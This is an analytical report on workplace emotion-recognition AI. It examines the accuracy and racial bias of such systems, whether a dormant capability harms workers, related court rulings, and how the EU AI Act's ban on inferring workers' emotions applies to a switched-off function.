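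Most of the products did worse on the spontaneous videos than on the posed ones. Such a drop can be steep. Dupré and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which software called CERT recognised 89 percent of intense, stereotypical expressions but only 21 percent of subtle ones, while people recognised 88 and 79 percent.

The researchers who built the collection chose the expected labels for the spontaneous videos using their own judgement. The comparison therefore tests whether products agree with other people's labels, and it cannot establish what the students felt. Only three of the 470 spontaneous videos were labelled "anger", so the test provides almost no evidence about spontaneous anger, which an employer might particularly want to detect. The products tested are also now old, and the most accurate one, Emotient's Facet, was already off the market.

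Errors may not affect everyone equally. *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions* (Rhue, 2018) tested two services, Face++ and Microsoft's Face API, on photographs of professional basketball players. Both gave Black players more negative scores than white players. Face++ rated Black players angrier even after Rhue controlled for how much they were smiling. Microsoft's service rated them more contemptuous when their expressions were ambiguous, but the difference disappeared as their smiles widened. Microsoft later withdrew emotion inference from the service.

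Rhue writes in The Conversation that the set contained 400 photographs, and that Face++ rated Black players twice as angry as white players on average. For example, Face++ scored the smiles of Darren Collison, who is Black, and Gordon Hayward, who is white, almost equally, at 48.7 and 48.1 out of 100, but rated Collison 27 percent angry and Hayward 0.13 percent. Nobody recorded what the players felt, but real differences in mood are unlikely to explain such a consistent gap in official team portraits.

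Khan and Stinson found a similar pattern in two research models, one trained on AffectNet and the other on RAF-DB. They counted how many of the faces that the models had given negative labels, such as anger or sadness, were smiling. The share was 23.4 percent for people observers had classed as white, 33 percent for those classed as Black and 37.7 percent for those classed as Southeast Asian. This measure is weaker than Rhue's matched comparison, because the share also depends on how often each group smiles in the photographs. But the result suggests that the problem did not end with the products of 2018.

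### HireVue's withdrawal of facial analysis

HireVue sells software that records video job interviews and can score the candidates. It once used their facial expressions in the scores. In 2019, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, complained about HireVue to the US Federal Trade Commission. HireVue claimed that its tools could measure qualities such as "emotional intelligence" and "psychological traits", but EPIC called the tools unproven and prone to bias (EPIC, 2021).

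HireVue stopped using facial analysis in March 2020 and announced the change the following January, according to Maurer (2021). The company said its language analysis had improved so much that "visual analysis no longer significantly added value to the assessments."

According to Kahn (2021), in *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit*, the company's chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, said nonverbal data contributed about 0.25 percent of a model's predictive power in most cases and about 4 percent for jobs with a lot of customer contact. HireVue's chief executive said the small gain was not worth the concern about bias.

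These figures are about predicting success in a job, not recognising emotions. A system could read feelings perfectly and still fail to predict who will be a good accountant. The figures do show that a company can spend years selling a function that adds very little to its product. However, they come from HireVue itself, which had a commercial reason to play down what it had just removed.

### Multimodal models in 2025 and 2026

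Multimodal models accept several kinds of input, such as text, sound and video. Some are general-purpose and may have a dormant ability to infer emotions. Most recent tests measure how well the models predict emotion labels.

The survey *Multimodal Large Language Models Meet Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Reasoning* (2025) found that general models without extra training were worse than specialised ones at recognising emotions in video. Models adapted to emotion tasks narrowed the gap. One of the survey's main tests, DFEW, uses clips from films, so a high score means the model agreed with raters about an actor's performance. *MME-Emotion* (2025) also grades the models' reasoning, using an automated method that human experts validated. But a model can give a sensible reason for a label and still be wrong about the person, so this benchmark also mainly tests whether models match the labels.

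Voice tests have another complication, because a model may judge emotion from the words and ignore the tone. *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models* (2026) examines what happens when the two conflict, as when somebody says "I'm fine" in a shaking voice. It notes that researchers have rarely measured how much of the emotion in their recordings is obvious from the words alone. A good score on such recordings may therefore be no evidence that a model can hear emotion in a voice.

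El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, tested whether software can tell what people feel. They trained models on podcast recordings that observers had rated, then compared the models' estimates with people's ratings of their own emotions. They also tested two language models, gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-32B, on transcripts. The ratings covered activation, which runs from calm to excited, and valence, which runs from negative to positive.

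The study measured agreement with the concordance correlation coefficient. For two sets of ratings *x* and *y*, it is

2 × cov(x, y) / (var(x) + var(y) + (mean(x) − mean(y))²)

where cov is the covariance, which measures how far the ratings rise and fall together, and var is the variance, which measures how widely each set is spread. The result is 1 if the ratings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it falls if one set is consistently higher than the other.

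The most informative recordings were 273 unscripted monologues, whose speakers rated their own emotions right afterwards. The table shows results for the voice model on activation and for one of the text models on valence.

| | Software and observers | Software and speakers | Observers and speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation, from voice | 0.48 | 0.03 | −0.04 |
| Valence, from text | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.30 |

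The software predicted observers' ratings fairly well and speakers' own ratings poorly. Human observers were no better at predicting the speakers' ratings, as one would expect if software learns the raters' view. A stronger model could match the observers' ratings more closely without learning anything about how excited the speakers felt.

Results were better on a second set of recordings, in which actors held conversations and later rated themselves while watching the video. The voice model reached 0.53 for activation on this set. But this is an easier test, because people who rate themselves from a recording are partly judging themselves as an observer would.

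### When few people are angry

Even a fairly accurate system can be wrong about most of the people it flags. In an example with invented figures, an employer uses one to detect anger among 1,000 workers, 5 percent of whom are angry. The system flags 70 percent of the angry workers (its sensitivity) and leaves 85 percent of the others unflagged (its specificity).

| | Angry | Not angry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
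| Flagged | 35 | 142.5 | 177.5 |
| Not flagged | 15 | 807.5 | 822.5 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The system flags about 178 people, of whom 35 are angry. The probability that a flagged worker is angry is therefore

(0.70 × 0.05) / (0.70 × 0.05 + 0.15 × 0.95) ≈ 0.20

or about 20 percent. The false alarms outnumber the correct flags because there are 19 workers who are not angry for every one who is. For half of the flags to be correct, the specificity would have to rise to about 96 percent.

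The flags still contain some information, since a flagged worker is about four times as likely to be angry as one chosen at random. That might help a researcher compare the average mood of two large groups, but it is of little use to a manager deciding how to treat one person. Repeated checks add to the problem, because a worker who is never angry would still get an average of three flags in 20 checks.

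Unequal error rates would make flags on some workers even less reliable. If specificity were 75 percent for one group, and anger were equally common in it, a flag on someone in that group would be correct about 13 percent of the time. The assumed sensitivity may also be too high. If the full textbook expression appears in only one of every eight episodes of anger, software that flagged only that expression would miss most episodes.

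### Context and additional signals

A reasonable reply is that people do not judge faces in isolation, and software need not either. It could combine the face with the voice, the words and the situation. *Context Reconsidered* gives a well-known example, a close-up of the tennis player Serena Williams just after she beat her sister Venus at the 2008 US Open. Viewers interpret her expression differently once they see the whole scene and realise she is celebrating.

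Another tennis study, *Examining the relation between emotional experiences and emotional expressions*, shows how much context can help. It looked at players' reactions during competitive matches. For the same player, strength of feeling and strength of expression had a correlation of 0.58 after winning a point and 0.64 after losing one, about twice the average of 0.30 that Durán and Fernández-Dols found. After a won point, each one-step increase in the intensity players reported nearly doubled the odds that coders would notice a positive expression.

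An office provides much less context than a tennis match. Anyone who knows who won a point can guess whether a player is pleased without seeing their face, but an office has no equivalent of the score. The tennis correlations are also based on comparing each player with themselves, so software that used those correlations would need a record of how each worker usually reacts. Barrett and colleagues list other influences on how people express emotion, including how much they have slept, who else is present and what has just happened. An employer would have to collect much of this information about its staff before the software could use it.

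Adding signals helps only if they provide new information about the feeling. Researchers have not found a bodily pattern, in heart rate or sweat for example, that identifies anger. The voice model in El-Tawil and colleagues' study was the best at predicting how excited speakers sounded to observers, but it was almost useless for predicting how excited the speakers said they felt.

Words are more promising. In the same study, gpt-oss-20B reached an agreement of 0.8 with speakers' own ratings of valence when they talked about things of great personal importance. At the lowest levels of importance, agreement on the monologues was close to zero. The 0.8 may be somewhat too high, because gpt-oss-20B also decided which passages were important, and the researchers checked only a tenth of its decisions for obvious errors. Valence also measures only how positive or negative a feeling is, so it does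 not separate anger from sadness or fear. The result is still the study's best evidence that software can estimate feelings, but it depends on people talking about what matters to them, so it does not apply to video of someone working silently at a desk.

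## Can a capability do harm before anyone uses it?

If an employer uses an emotion-recognition function that misreads faces, a worker can miss out on a promotion. It is less obvious that the function can harm anyone while it is off.

### The case for harmlessness

Something harms a worker only if it makes the worker's life go worse. Emotion inference does this by producing an estimate that somebody sees or acts on. While the function is off, it produces no estimate for a manager to read or use in deciding on a pay rise or dismissal. A worker in front of a camera with a dormant emotion function therefore has the same day as they would in front of a camera without one.

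Defenders of this view can also appeal to consistency. If the mere ability to do wrong counted as harm, a kitchen knife would harm everyone in the house, and a phone with a voice recorder would harm everyone within earshot. General-purpose models would be worse, because nobody can list everything they can do. Regulators could not use this standard to choose which tools to worry about, because almost every useful tool would fail it.

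The argument that a capability does no harm before anyone uses it is strong for functions that never run, and anyone who rejects it has to explain where the harm comes from. It does not cover functions that run and discard their results.

### Presence makes misuse cheaper

According to one explanation, only use does harm, but an installed function makes harmful use more likely. This explanation has three premises. People activate a function when they expect the benefit to outweigh the effort and expense. Activating a function that is already in the product takes less effort and expense than obtaining one. And some of the people tempted by this difference would use the function to harm someone.

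Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi (2023) give an example of such a person in *Emotion AI at Work*, for which they interviewed 15 American workers about emotion monitoring. One worker, an audit manager, recalled that her company had dismissed a woman without cause. She thought emotion data could help an employer "build a case" in situations like that, and imagined managers using the software "on an as-needed basis". Hardly anyone would buy and install an emotion recognition system for a single dismissal, but if the function were already in the office software, a manager might well turn it on for a week.

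Some direct evidence also supports the premise that a capability takes less effort to use when the equipment is already in place. *WELD* (2025), a dataset of workplace emotions, covers several years of facial expressions at one organisation. Recording for that long was practical because it used existing security cameras. *WELD* contrasts this method with wearable sensors, which staff have to charge, wear and calibrate, and with studies that repeatedly ask people how they feel, which rarely last more than four weeks.

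A simple model shows what this does to deterrence. Suppose an employer misuses the function if

b > c + qF

where b is the employer's expected gain, c is the cost of getting the function working, q is the probability of getting caught and F is the penalty. Say that c is £15,000 for an employer starting from nothing and £500 for one whose product already contains the function. To keep the temptation the same, the expected penalty, qF, would have to rise by £14,500. If regulators catch one misuse in 20, the penalty itself would have to rise by £290,000. The figures are invented, but the last step matters in practice, because emotion inference is easy to hide and q is therefore likely to be small.

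The best objection is that an installed function may save its user little effort, because free emotion models have already made it easier to start from nothing and an employer might have the cameras and connections anyway. Making a function easier to use also encourages good uses. A team leader at a factory with dangerous machinery told Roemmich and colleagues that detecting fatigue could prevent accidents, although she worried about errors.

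Even if the premises hold, they establish only a risk of injury. A driver who speeds through a village at night without hitting anyone has still created such a risk. Most countries punish speeding because of that risk, and a legislature could restrict dormant capabilities for the same reason. But it would need some idea of how much they raise the risk, and these sources do not give a figure.

### Workers who cannot tell that it is off

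A worker who suspects that a camera can infer emotions, and cannot check whether it is doing so, might behave as if it were. The harm would then begin before the camera measured anything. This can happen only if the worker knows or suspects that the function exists, doubts the assurance that it is off, and suffers from that doubt.

Roemmich and colleagues' interviews show how monitoring can affect people who know about it. Six of the 15 workers knew that their employers used emotion inference. One teacher said she controlled her voice and face during remote lessons so that the software analysing them would not detect stress or her disagreement with a lesson plan. A customer service worker received prompts to smile more, and had to stay upbeat with customers who insulted her for being Black. Some workers tried not to feel negative emotions at work.

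The other nine did not know of any such monitoring. The researchers asked them to imagine that equipment they had already described, such as security cameras, could also detect their emotions. A school staff member said that "the only place I could really relax is outside of work". An insurance claims adjuster expected to feel "a bit paranoid" if he knew it was happening.

Fifteen interviews cannot show how common these reactions are. In *Data Subjects’ Perspectives on Emotion Artificial Intelligence Use in the Workplace*, Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues analysed written answers from 395 American adults who had read scenarios about beneficial uses of emotion inference at work. About 32 percent saw no benefit to themselves. Some expected to display the emotions their employer wanted, and others expected to refuse to comply, for example by quitting. The 32 percent is not a national estimate,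 because the researchers oversampled people of colour, gender minorities and people with experience of mental illness.

A separate survey of nearly 600 people, described in University of Michigan School of Information's *Feeling unheard* (2025), also found low comfort with emotion inference in all 11 settings, including the workplace. Roemmich and Andalibi's *Emotion Inferences in the Workplace and Healthcare* reports another part of the survey that Corvite and colleagues drew on. Two groups of American adults, one of 300 and one of 385, judged 56 scenarios generally unfavourably, even though every scenario assumed consent and confidentiality. They were more favourable to emotion inference at work when its purpose was safety or mental health support for a whole group. A dormant function has no declared purpose, so a worker who learns about it has to guess what it might be for.

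All these people were reacting to monitoring that was on, or that they imagined was on. Research on home devices comes closer to the case of a function that its maker says is off. *Physically-intuitive Privacy and Security* (Do, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes smart speaker owners who unplug the speaker because they do not trust its mute button. This distrust can persist even if the button does stop the microphone from capturing sound. Laptop owners likewise cover their webcams because they doubt the indicator light. Do and colleagues attribute the distrust to controls that give no sign of how they work and to owners' knowledge that manufacturers profit from personal data. In an online experiment with 261 people, Ahmad, Akter and colleagues found that participants considered devices with built-in physical controls more trustworthy than devices without them.

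An owner who doubts that a function is really off can unplug the device or cover it with tape. A worker usually cannot do either to an employer's camera, and may only be able to control their own facial expressions. This suggests that doubt could do more harm at work than at home, but that is an inference, because none of these studies compared workers who knew about a switched-off emotion function with workers whose equipment did not have one. The studies also mostly recorded what people said they would do, and people often predict their own behaviour badly.

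A sceptic can accept all of this and still argue that the harm comes from believing in the capability rather than from the capability itself. Somebody who wrongly believes that an ordinary camera reads emotions will guard their face just as carefully. Somebody who has never heard of the dormant function will relax in front of the camera that has it. The claims adjuster's paranoia depended on his knowing about the function. If belief causes the harm, an employer could apparently prevent it by not telling employees about the function.

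Keeping a dormant function secret prevents suspicion only until somebody finds it, and staff then have less reason to believe the employer's next assurance. Their suspicion is often reasonable. Tech Brew reports that the insurer MetLife has for years used AI to monitor the energy, pace and tone of call centre workers' voices, and that Burger King has begun testing a headset that rates the friendliness of its drive-through staff. A worker who knows about such systems has grounds for suspicion on learning that the office camera could do something similar. The employer can be held responsible for that suspicion if it installed the function and gave staff no way to check that it was off. The sceptic is right, however, that a capability nobody suspects does no harm before it is used.

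### Power that nobody uses

The philosopher Philip Pettit offers a way to object even to a capability that nobody knows about. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argued that freedom means more than an absence of interference. A slave with a kind master might live for years without being stopped from doing anything, but Pettit holds that the slave is unfree the whole time, because the master could interfere at any time and nothing forces him to consider the slave's interests. Pettit calls this domination.

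Andrew Roberts, a legal scholar, applied the idea to privacy in *A Republican Account of the Value of Privacy* (2015). People who learn things about someone may gain a power to interfere in that person's choices, and on Roberts's account this is a loss of freedom even if they never use it. With a dormant capability, the employer has only the means to learn something, so the argument applies only if an unchecked power to obtain such knowledge also dominates people.

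The premise is plausible where workers have no say. One of Roemmich and colleagues' interviewees said that staff at a call centre using webcams to monitor emotions had to sign a consent form to keep their jobs, and that a colleague who would not sign had to leave. An employer who can get consent this way could activate a dormant function the same way, or without asking.

The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reject Pettit's account because they think a power reduces freedom only to the extent that its holder is likely to use it. If they are right, the republican argument adds little to the argument about easier misuse, because both depend on probability. Thomas Simpson, in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017), argues that almost any large enough group could overpower an individual if its members acted together, so if unused power is enough for domination, nobody has ever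 been free. Similarly, employers in much of the United States can already dismiss people without giving a reason, and a dormant emotion function may look trivial next to that power.

Republicans can reply that only unchecked power counts as domination. This helps with the kitchen knife example, because a person who stabs someone leaves a victim and evidence, and faces the police. A manager who can secretly turn on emotion inference faces no comparable check, since workers cannot complain about something they cannot detect. The reply also narrows the argument. If workers' representatives could veto activation and read a reliable record of it, the manager's power would be checked even with the function still installed.

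### How courts treat unused powers and data

European judges have accepted something close to the republican view in cases of secret state surveillance. In *Case of Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), a Russian editor complained to the European Court of Human Rights about a system that required mobile operators to install equipment giving the security service access to calls. Zakharov could not prove that anyone had listened to his calls, but the court examined the whole system anyway. It found unanimously that it violated the right to respect for private life and correspondence, as Human Rights Law Centre's *Secret surveillance in Russia violates the right to privacy* reports.

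Under the ruling, an unused power breaches privacy only in certain conditions. The judges first asked whether the law could affect the applicant, and it could, because it covered everyone who used a mobile phone. They then asked whether Russia gave people who suspected surveillance an effective way to challenge it. Strasbourg Observers (2015), a blog about the court, explains that because Russia did not, the existence of the legislation was itself an interference, and Zakharov did not even have to show that he was at risk of interception. In a country with effective remedies, an applicant would have to show that their own situation put them at risk.

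The second question resembles Pettit's concern with checks. The court also held that people without a remedy have good reason to suspect surveillance, and that the threat of it restricts how freely they communicate. This resembles the argument about workers who cannot tell whether monitoring is off. But the case concerned a state's powers under its own laws. Unused software gives an employer much less power than that, and the European Convention on Human Rights directly binds states, not companies.

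The US Supreme Court took a narrower view of harm in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), a case about stored data. TransUnion, a credit reporting agency, sold an alert that marked people as a "potential match" if their names matched names on a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and others. The alert wrongly flagged thousands of law-abiding people. Of the 8,185 people in the class that sued, TransUnion had sent reports on 1,853 to businesses during the period at issue. The other 6,332 had the alert only in the company's internal files. The majority held that these 6,332 had not shown concrete harm and so could not seek damages in federal court for TransUnion's failure to use reasonable procedures.

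The majority compared an unsent alert to an insulting letter that its writer keeps in a desk drawer. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2021) summarises the holding as saying that a risk of harm that never materialises is not enough. The vote was five to four, and Nixon Peabody (2021), a law firm, notes the unusual alignment in which the three liberal justices joined a dissent by the conservative Justice Thomas. The dissenters did not think it speculative that TransUnion, whose business is selling credit reports, would sell a report containing such an alert. TransUnion had sent out reports on about 23 percent of the class in seven months.

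A worker seeking damages for a dormant emotion function would have a weaker claim than the 6,332, because TransUnion had already produced false statements about those people, whereas a function that has never run has produced nothing. But the majority noted that the 6,332 had not shown that they knew about the alerts or that the risk had distressed them, so evidence that workers knew about a function and suffered from the uncertainty might help. The majority also accepted that someone who faces a serious and imminent risk can ask a court to prevent it.

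The earlier decision in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013) makes that route harder. Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged an American surveillance law, and some had changed how they worked because of it, for example by travelling to meet contacts instead of telephoning them. The Supreme Court, again by five votes to four, held that they could not sue, because they had not shown that interception was certainly impending and could not create a case by spending money to avoid a harm they feared. *Clapper* is a closer American counterpart to *Zakharov* than *TransUnion* is, and the two courts disagreed about whether living under a possible threat is an injury. *TransUnion* differs from *Zakharov* partly because the claimants wanted money. Zakharov received his legal costs, but the Strasbourg court treated its finding of a violation as sufficient redress for any distress.

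### Does inaccuracy make a capability safer?

A dormant emotion function can be dangerous even if the software can hardly tell what people feel. An employer who can't learn a worker's real feelings from it can still act on a wrong label. The factory team leader told Roemmich and colleagues that people take her for stoic or upset when she is happy, and she feared that software would make the same mistake and damage her reputation.

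A correct inference can do as much damage as a wrong one. A healthcare aide in the same study described a colleague who was feeling low because of a pregnancy she had not disclosed. The employer's monitoring picked up her negative emotions, and the colleague felt forced to reveal the pregnancy to explain them. The employer eventually told her to improve or quit, and she left. The software seems to have been broadly right about how she felt, so better accuracy would not have protected her.

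Corvite and colleagues likewise argue that some harms would remain even if developers fixed inaccuracy and bias. *Towards Accounting for the Human in Emotion Recognition Technologies* summarises research in which people found accurate inferences uncomfortable and a threat to their agency. In the Institute for the Future of Work's *When machines misread our feelings* (2025), Emine Akar argues that technical improvement misses the point, because people who know a machine is grading their expressions may start performing for it. They can do that whether or not the grades are right.

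Inaccuracy could still make harm less likely by reducing demand. HireVue dropped facial analysis after concluding that it added too little to its assessments to justify the concern about bias. This protection works only if the buyer wants correct answers and learns that the software does not provide them. The audit manager wanted "concrete data" to support a dismissal, and a false reading of anger would serve that purpose as well as a true one.

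As a system improves, it misjudges fewer people but exposes the feelings of more. How much harm each does depends on how the employer uses the results, so an error rate cannot show whether the capability is safe. The error rate may also change, because the maker can replace a weak model in an ordinary update while the function is still off. An employer who turns the function on a year later would then be using software that nobody had assessed when the product was bought.

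## What do European rules say about emotion inference that is present but unused at work?

Since 2 February 2025, European Union law has prohibited employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. The law is less clear about a product that could do this but has the function switched off. An employer who never turns the function on does not infer anyone's emotions. But the ban also applies to companies that sell such systems, so a seller may break it even if no employer uses the function.

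The ban on emotion inference at work is in Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act. The fullest guide to its meaning is the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The Commission published them in February 2025 and formally adopted them on 29 July as C(2025) 5052. They are not binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

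### What Article 5(1)(f) prohibits

The article covers three acts: placing a system on the market, putting it into service "for this specific purpose", and using it.

A company places a system on the market when it first supplies the system in the EU in the course of business, whether or not it charges. The system can be a download, a cloud service or software inside a camera. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act with the 2026 changes marked, shows that the Act covers providers established anywhere.

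"Putting into service" means supplying a system to a deployer for first use, or building one for one's own use. A bank that writes its own software for monitoring calls puts that software into service even though it sells nothing. The words "for this specific purpose" come directly after "putting into service" in the article. The dispute about functions that are switched off is partly about whether those words also limit "placing on the market".

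The Act does not define "use", but the European Commission interprets the term broadly to include any point in a system's life and any misuse, even misuse that the provider could not have foreseen. Paragraph 14 of the February text gives the example of an employer who breaks the law by using a system to infer emotions at work, even though its terms of use exclude this.

All three acts concern systems that infer emotions, and the Commission limits this to inferences from biometric data. The ban therefore covers software that judges a writer's mood from the way they type, but not software that judges the tone of an article from its words. By the same logic, an employer could probably use software to rate a call-centre worker's mood from a transcript of a call, but not from the sound of the worker's voice. This is odd if the ban rests partly on doubts about accuracy, because words can be a better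 guide to feelings than tone of voice.

The Act does not count pain or fatigue as emotions, so the ban allows the fatigue detection that a factory team leader told Roemmich and colleagues could prevent accidents. A broadcaster may also count how often its newsreaders smile, but it may not use the smiles to conclude that they are happy. Suppliers cannot avoid the ban by renaming an emotion, since the Commission treats an "angry attitude" as an emotion.

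The Act's definition of an emotion recognition system includes intentions, but the ban in Article 5(1)(f) mentions only emotions. In *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, considers it unclear whether the ban covers software that predicts from an employee's face in meetings that they mean to resign. It also reports that the Dutch data protection authority thinks the ban does cover intentions, and one paragraph of the Commission's Guidelines supports that view.

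The Future of Privacy Forum raises a more serious doubt about what counts as biometric data. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, data are biometric only if they allow or confirm the unique identification of a person. The AI Act's definition omits this condition, and the Commission applies that definition to the ban. But under recital 14 of the Act, the definition should be interpreted in the light of the GDPR. If a court added the GDPR's condition, much emotion software could fall outside the ban, because software can rate a voice as angry without being able to identify the speaker.

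The ban applies only at work and in education, but the European Commission defines both broadly. A workplace can be an office, a shop, a car or a video call, and the ban also protects contractors, trainees, volunteers and job applicants. It does not protect customers, so a supermarket may use cameras to detect a shopper who seems about to commit a robbery, as long as it does not track its employees' emotions and has sufficient safeguards.

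The Commission interprets the exception for medical and safety reasons narrowly. Therapeutic uses must involve certified medical devices, and looking for burnout or depression among staff does not qualify. Safety covers protecting life and health but not preventing theft. An employer could measure the stress of people who handle dangerous chemicals, but could not then use the results to assess their performance. The exception also depends on the system's intended use, so a provider who says a function has no use could not easily claim it is there for medical reasons.

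The Commission allows one more use, which is not in the Act. A call centre may analyse workers' emotions to train them if it does not share the results with human resources staff and the results do not affect anyone's job. This gives suppliers a lawful reason to include staff analysis in a product, although it depends entirely on non-binding guidance.

### Does selling a switched-off function break the law?

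The answer depends on whether a product counts as an AI system "to infer emotions" because its provider intends it for that purpose (the purpose reading) or because it is capable of doing so (the capability reading).

The purpose reading fits most of the text. The Act's definition of an emotion recognition system includes the words "for the purpose of", and the European Commission considers that definition relevant to the ban. The Commission also reads a neighbouring ban this way. Article 5(1)(e) prohibits AI systems that build face recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or security cameras. Both bans have the words "for this specific purpose" in the same position. The Commission nevertheless applies those words in Article 5(1)(e) to sales as well, and concludes that that ban does not cover every tool someone could use to build such a database.

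The best evidence for the purpose reading is how the Commission treats general-purpose systems. It says the provider of a system that can recognise emotions may exclude prohibited uses in its terms and instructions. This advice would make little sense if selling the system to an employer were already illegal. A strict capability reading could also stop companies from selling many general-purpose models to employers, because a model that accepts sound or pictures may well be able to guess someone's mood.

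Supporters of the capability reading can cite footnote 152 of the February text. One of the Commission's conditions for the ban is that the system infers emotions. The footnote adds an alternative, that "the technology is capable of inferring emotions", and ties it to when a provider places the system on the market. Supporters can also argue that lawmakers banned sales to prevent harm before anyone uses a system. If a switch and a disclaimer were enough to make a sale legal, any supplier could sell workplace emotion inference switched off and leave the customer to turn it on.

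The footnote is weaker evidence than it looks. No system infers anything at the moment of sale, even one sold openly for monitoring workers' moods. The Commission may have added the words about capability only to clarify that the ban covers such a system before it starts running. If so, the footnote doesn't show whether the ban also covers a function that the provider says nobody should use.

The argument about prevention is stronger, and the Commission partly accepts it. The Commission says providers are responsible for not selling systems "reasonably likely to behave or be directly used" in a prohibited way. A provider could therefore be at fault without intending the prohibited use, but not merely because its product is capable of it. A regulator would have to judge how likely that use is, given who buys the product and how easily they can turn the function on.

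Under this test, a general-purpose model with an unadvertised skill should be treated differently from call-centre software with a menu item called "agent mood". Employers buy such software to manage calls and staff, and they have few lawful uses for that menu item apart from training. A contract clause forbidding its use would not make that use much less likely.

The Commission takes a similar view of disclaimers in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The draft covers high-risk systems, which are legal under the Act but subject to strict requirements. Under the draft, a provider cannot keep a product out of this category merely by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service if its examples or marketing promote them. A regulator could reasonably apply the same reasoning to the ban.

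The Future of Privacy Forum considers it unclear whether the ban covers a product that can infer emotions but whose main task is something else, such as transcribing meetings. The Commission's examples make clear that the ban applies when the emotion function is used. A university may track students' eyes during an online exam to detect cheating, but may not also use the system to detect anxiety. The examples leave unclear whether the ban applies if the software can detect anxiety but the university never uses that function.

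### What providers of general-purpose systems have to do

Providers of general-purpose systems remain responsible even though their products have many uses. The European Commission expects them to build in safeguards against foreseeable prohibited uses, where feasible and proportionate, and to exclude those uses in their terms. Deployers must not bypass the safeguards. BioDiritto's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), a summary from the University of Trento, describes the same expectations in the version adopted in July.

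For emotion inference, the Commission accepts that a provider may be able to do little more than write clear terms and instructions. The same analysis of a voice can be legal if the speaker is a customer and illegal if the speaker is an employee, and the provider may not know which applies. A provider that learns a particular customer is breaking the ban must act. The Commission says a provider may learn this from somebody who reports the misuse, or from its own checks if it runs the system on its own platform. It also says that providers should not monitor everything their customers do.

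These expectations are modest for a practice that the EU considers an unacceptable risk. A company that hosts its service, as Amazon does with Rekognition, is also expected to do more than one that lets customers download a model, since only the host can see its customers' requests. The Act's exemption for open-source systems does not cover prohibited practices, so a developer who released a free tool for monitoring workers' moods would still break the law.

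### A call-centre product at the time of sale

Suppose an American company sells software to a call centre in Lisbon in January 2028. The software analyses customers' voices and alerts the worker on the call when a customer sounds angry. It can analyse the worker's voice in the same way, but the supplier ships this function switched off, and its terms forbid buyers in the EU from turning it on.

By then, all the relevant parts of the AI Act will apply:

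| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on inferring workers' emotions | 2 February 2025 |
| Fines for breaking the ban | 2 August 2025 |
| Duty to tell people that they are exposed to emotion recognition | 2 August 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk systems, including emotion recognition | 2 December 2027 |

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the new date.

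The ban does not cover analysing customers, but doing so makes the software high-risk. The European Commission gives almost the same example in its 2026 draft, a system that judges from callers' voices whether they are happy or angry. It adds that a system can be high-risk before anyone uses it, because the provider has to assess the intended use before the sale. The provider therefore has to manage risks, check the quality of its data, write technical documentation and make human oversight possible.

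These duties affect the staff function even though it is off. Article 9 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to assess the risks of both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. A manager turning on staff analysis is an obvious example of such misuse. Even if the purpose reading of the ban is correct, the supplier would have to consider how to prevent this, and a regulator could ask to see what it had decided.

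The protection is partly accidental because it depends on the customer function. If the software only transcribed calls, with both emotion functions turned off and clearly excluded in all the supplier's materials, it would probably not be high-risk. The supplier would then have no duty under Article 9 to assess what a manager might do with the staff function.

The call centre itself must follow the supplier's instructions, assign people to oversee the system, and inform its workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace. It must also tell callers about the emotion analysis. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations* describes this duty, which comes from Article 50(3) and has applied since August 2026. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, by the law firm COBALT, confirms that the postponement of the high-risk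 rules did not affect this duty.

Article 50(3) does not require anyone to tell workers about the staff function, because it protects people exposed to emotion recognition, and nobody is exposed while the function is off. The general notice to workers might mention the function, but the call centre could probably describe the system without listing everything the system can do.

A system that analyses customers' emotions can also analyse workers' by accident, for example if a call recording does not separate the two voices. The European Commission gives a similar example of a football stadium, where a system that looks for aggressive behaviour will also capture the security staff. It considers such a system outside the ban if assessing employees is not the main aim, and requires the deployer to take precautions and ensure that employees do not suffer for it. A call centre that could record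 each speaker separately would have less justification than the stadium for capturing its workers.

### When a manager switches on staff analysis

Six months later, a manager in Lisbon turns on staff analysis to find out which workers sound irritated with customers. The call centre is now breaking the ban. The supplier's terms do not protect it, and neither would telling the workers or getting their signed consent, since the article has no exception for consent.

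The deployer is the company, not the manager. The European Commission says that employees who act within a company's procedures and under its control are not deployers. It does not explain what happens if a manager secretly breaks the company's rules. The company would probably find it harder to blame the manager if any manager could access the setting and nobody checked it.

The supplier's position depends on how it built the switch. If turning the function on required a key that the supplier refused to issue in the EU, the supplier could argue that the prohibited use was unlikely. If the setting was in the ordinary menu, the supplier could rely on little except its terms. In either case, it would have to act once it learned what the call centre was doing, perhaps by disabling the function remotely.

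Under Article 25, a customer can take on a provider's duties by putting its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or changing the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The Lisbon software is already high-risk, so the call centre could become its provider only by rebranding or substantially modifying it. Broadly, a modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects the system's compliance or changes its purpose. Using a switch that the supplier built and assessed might not meet this test. This matters little here, because fulfilling a provider's duties would not make a prohibited use legal.

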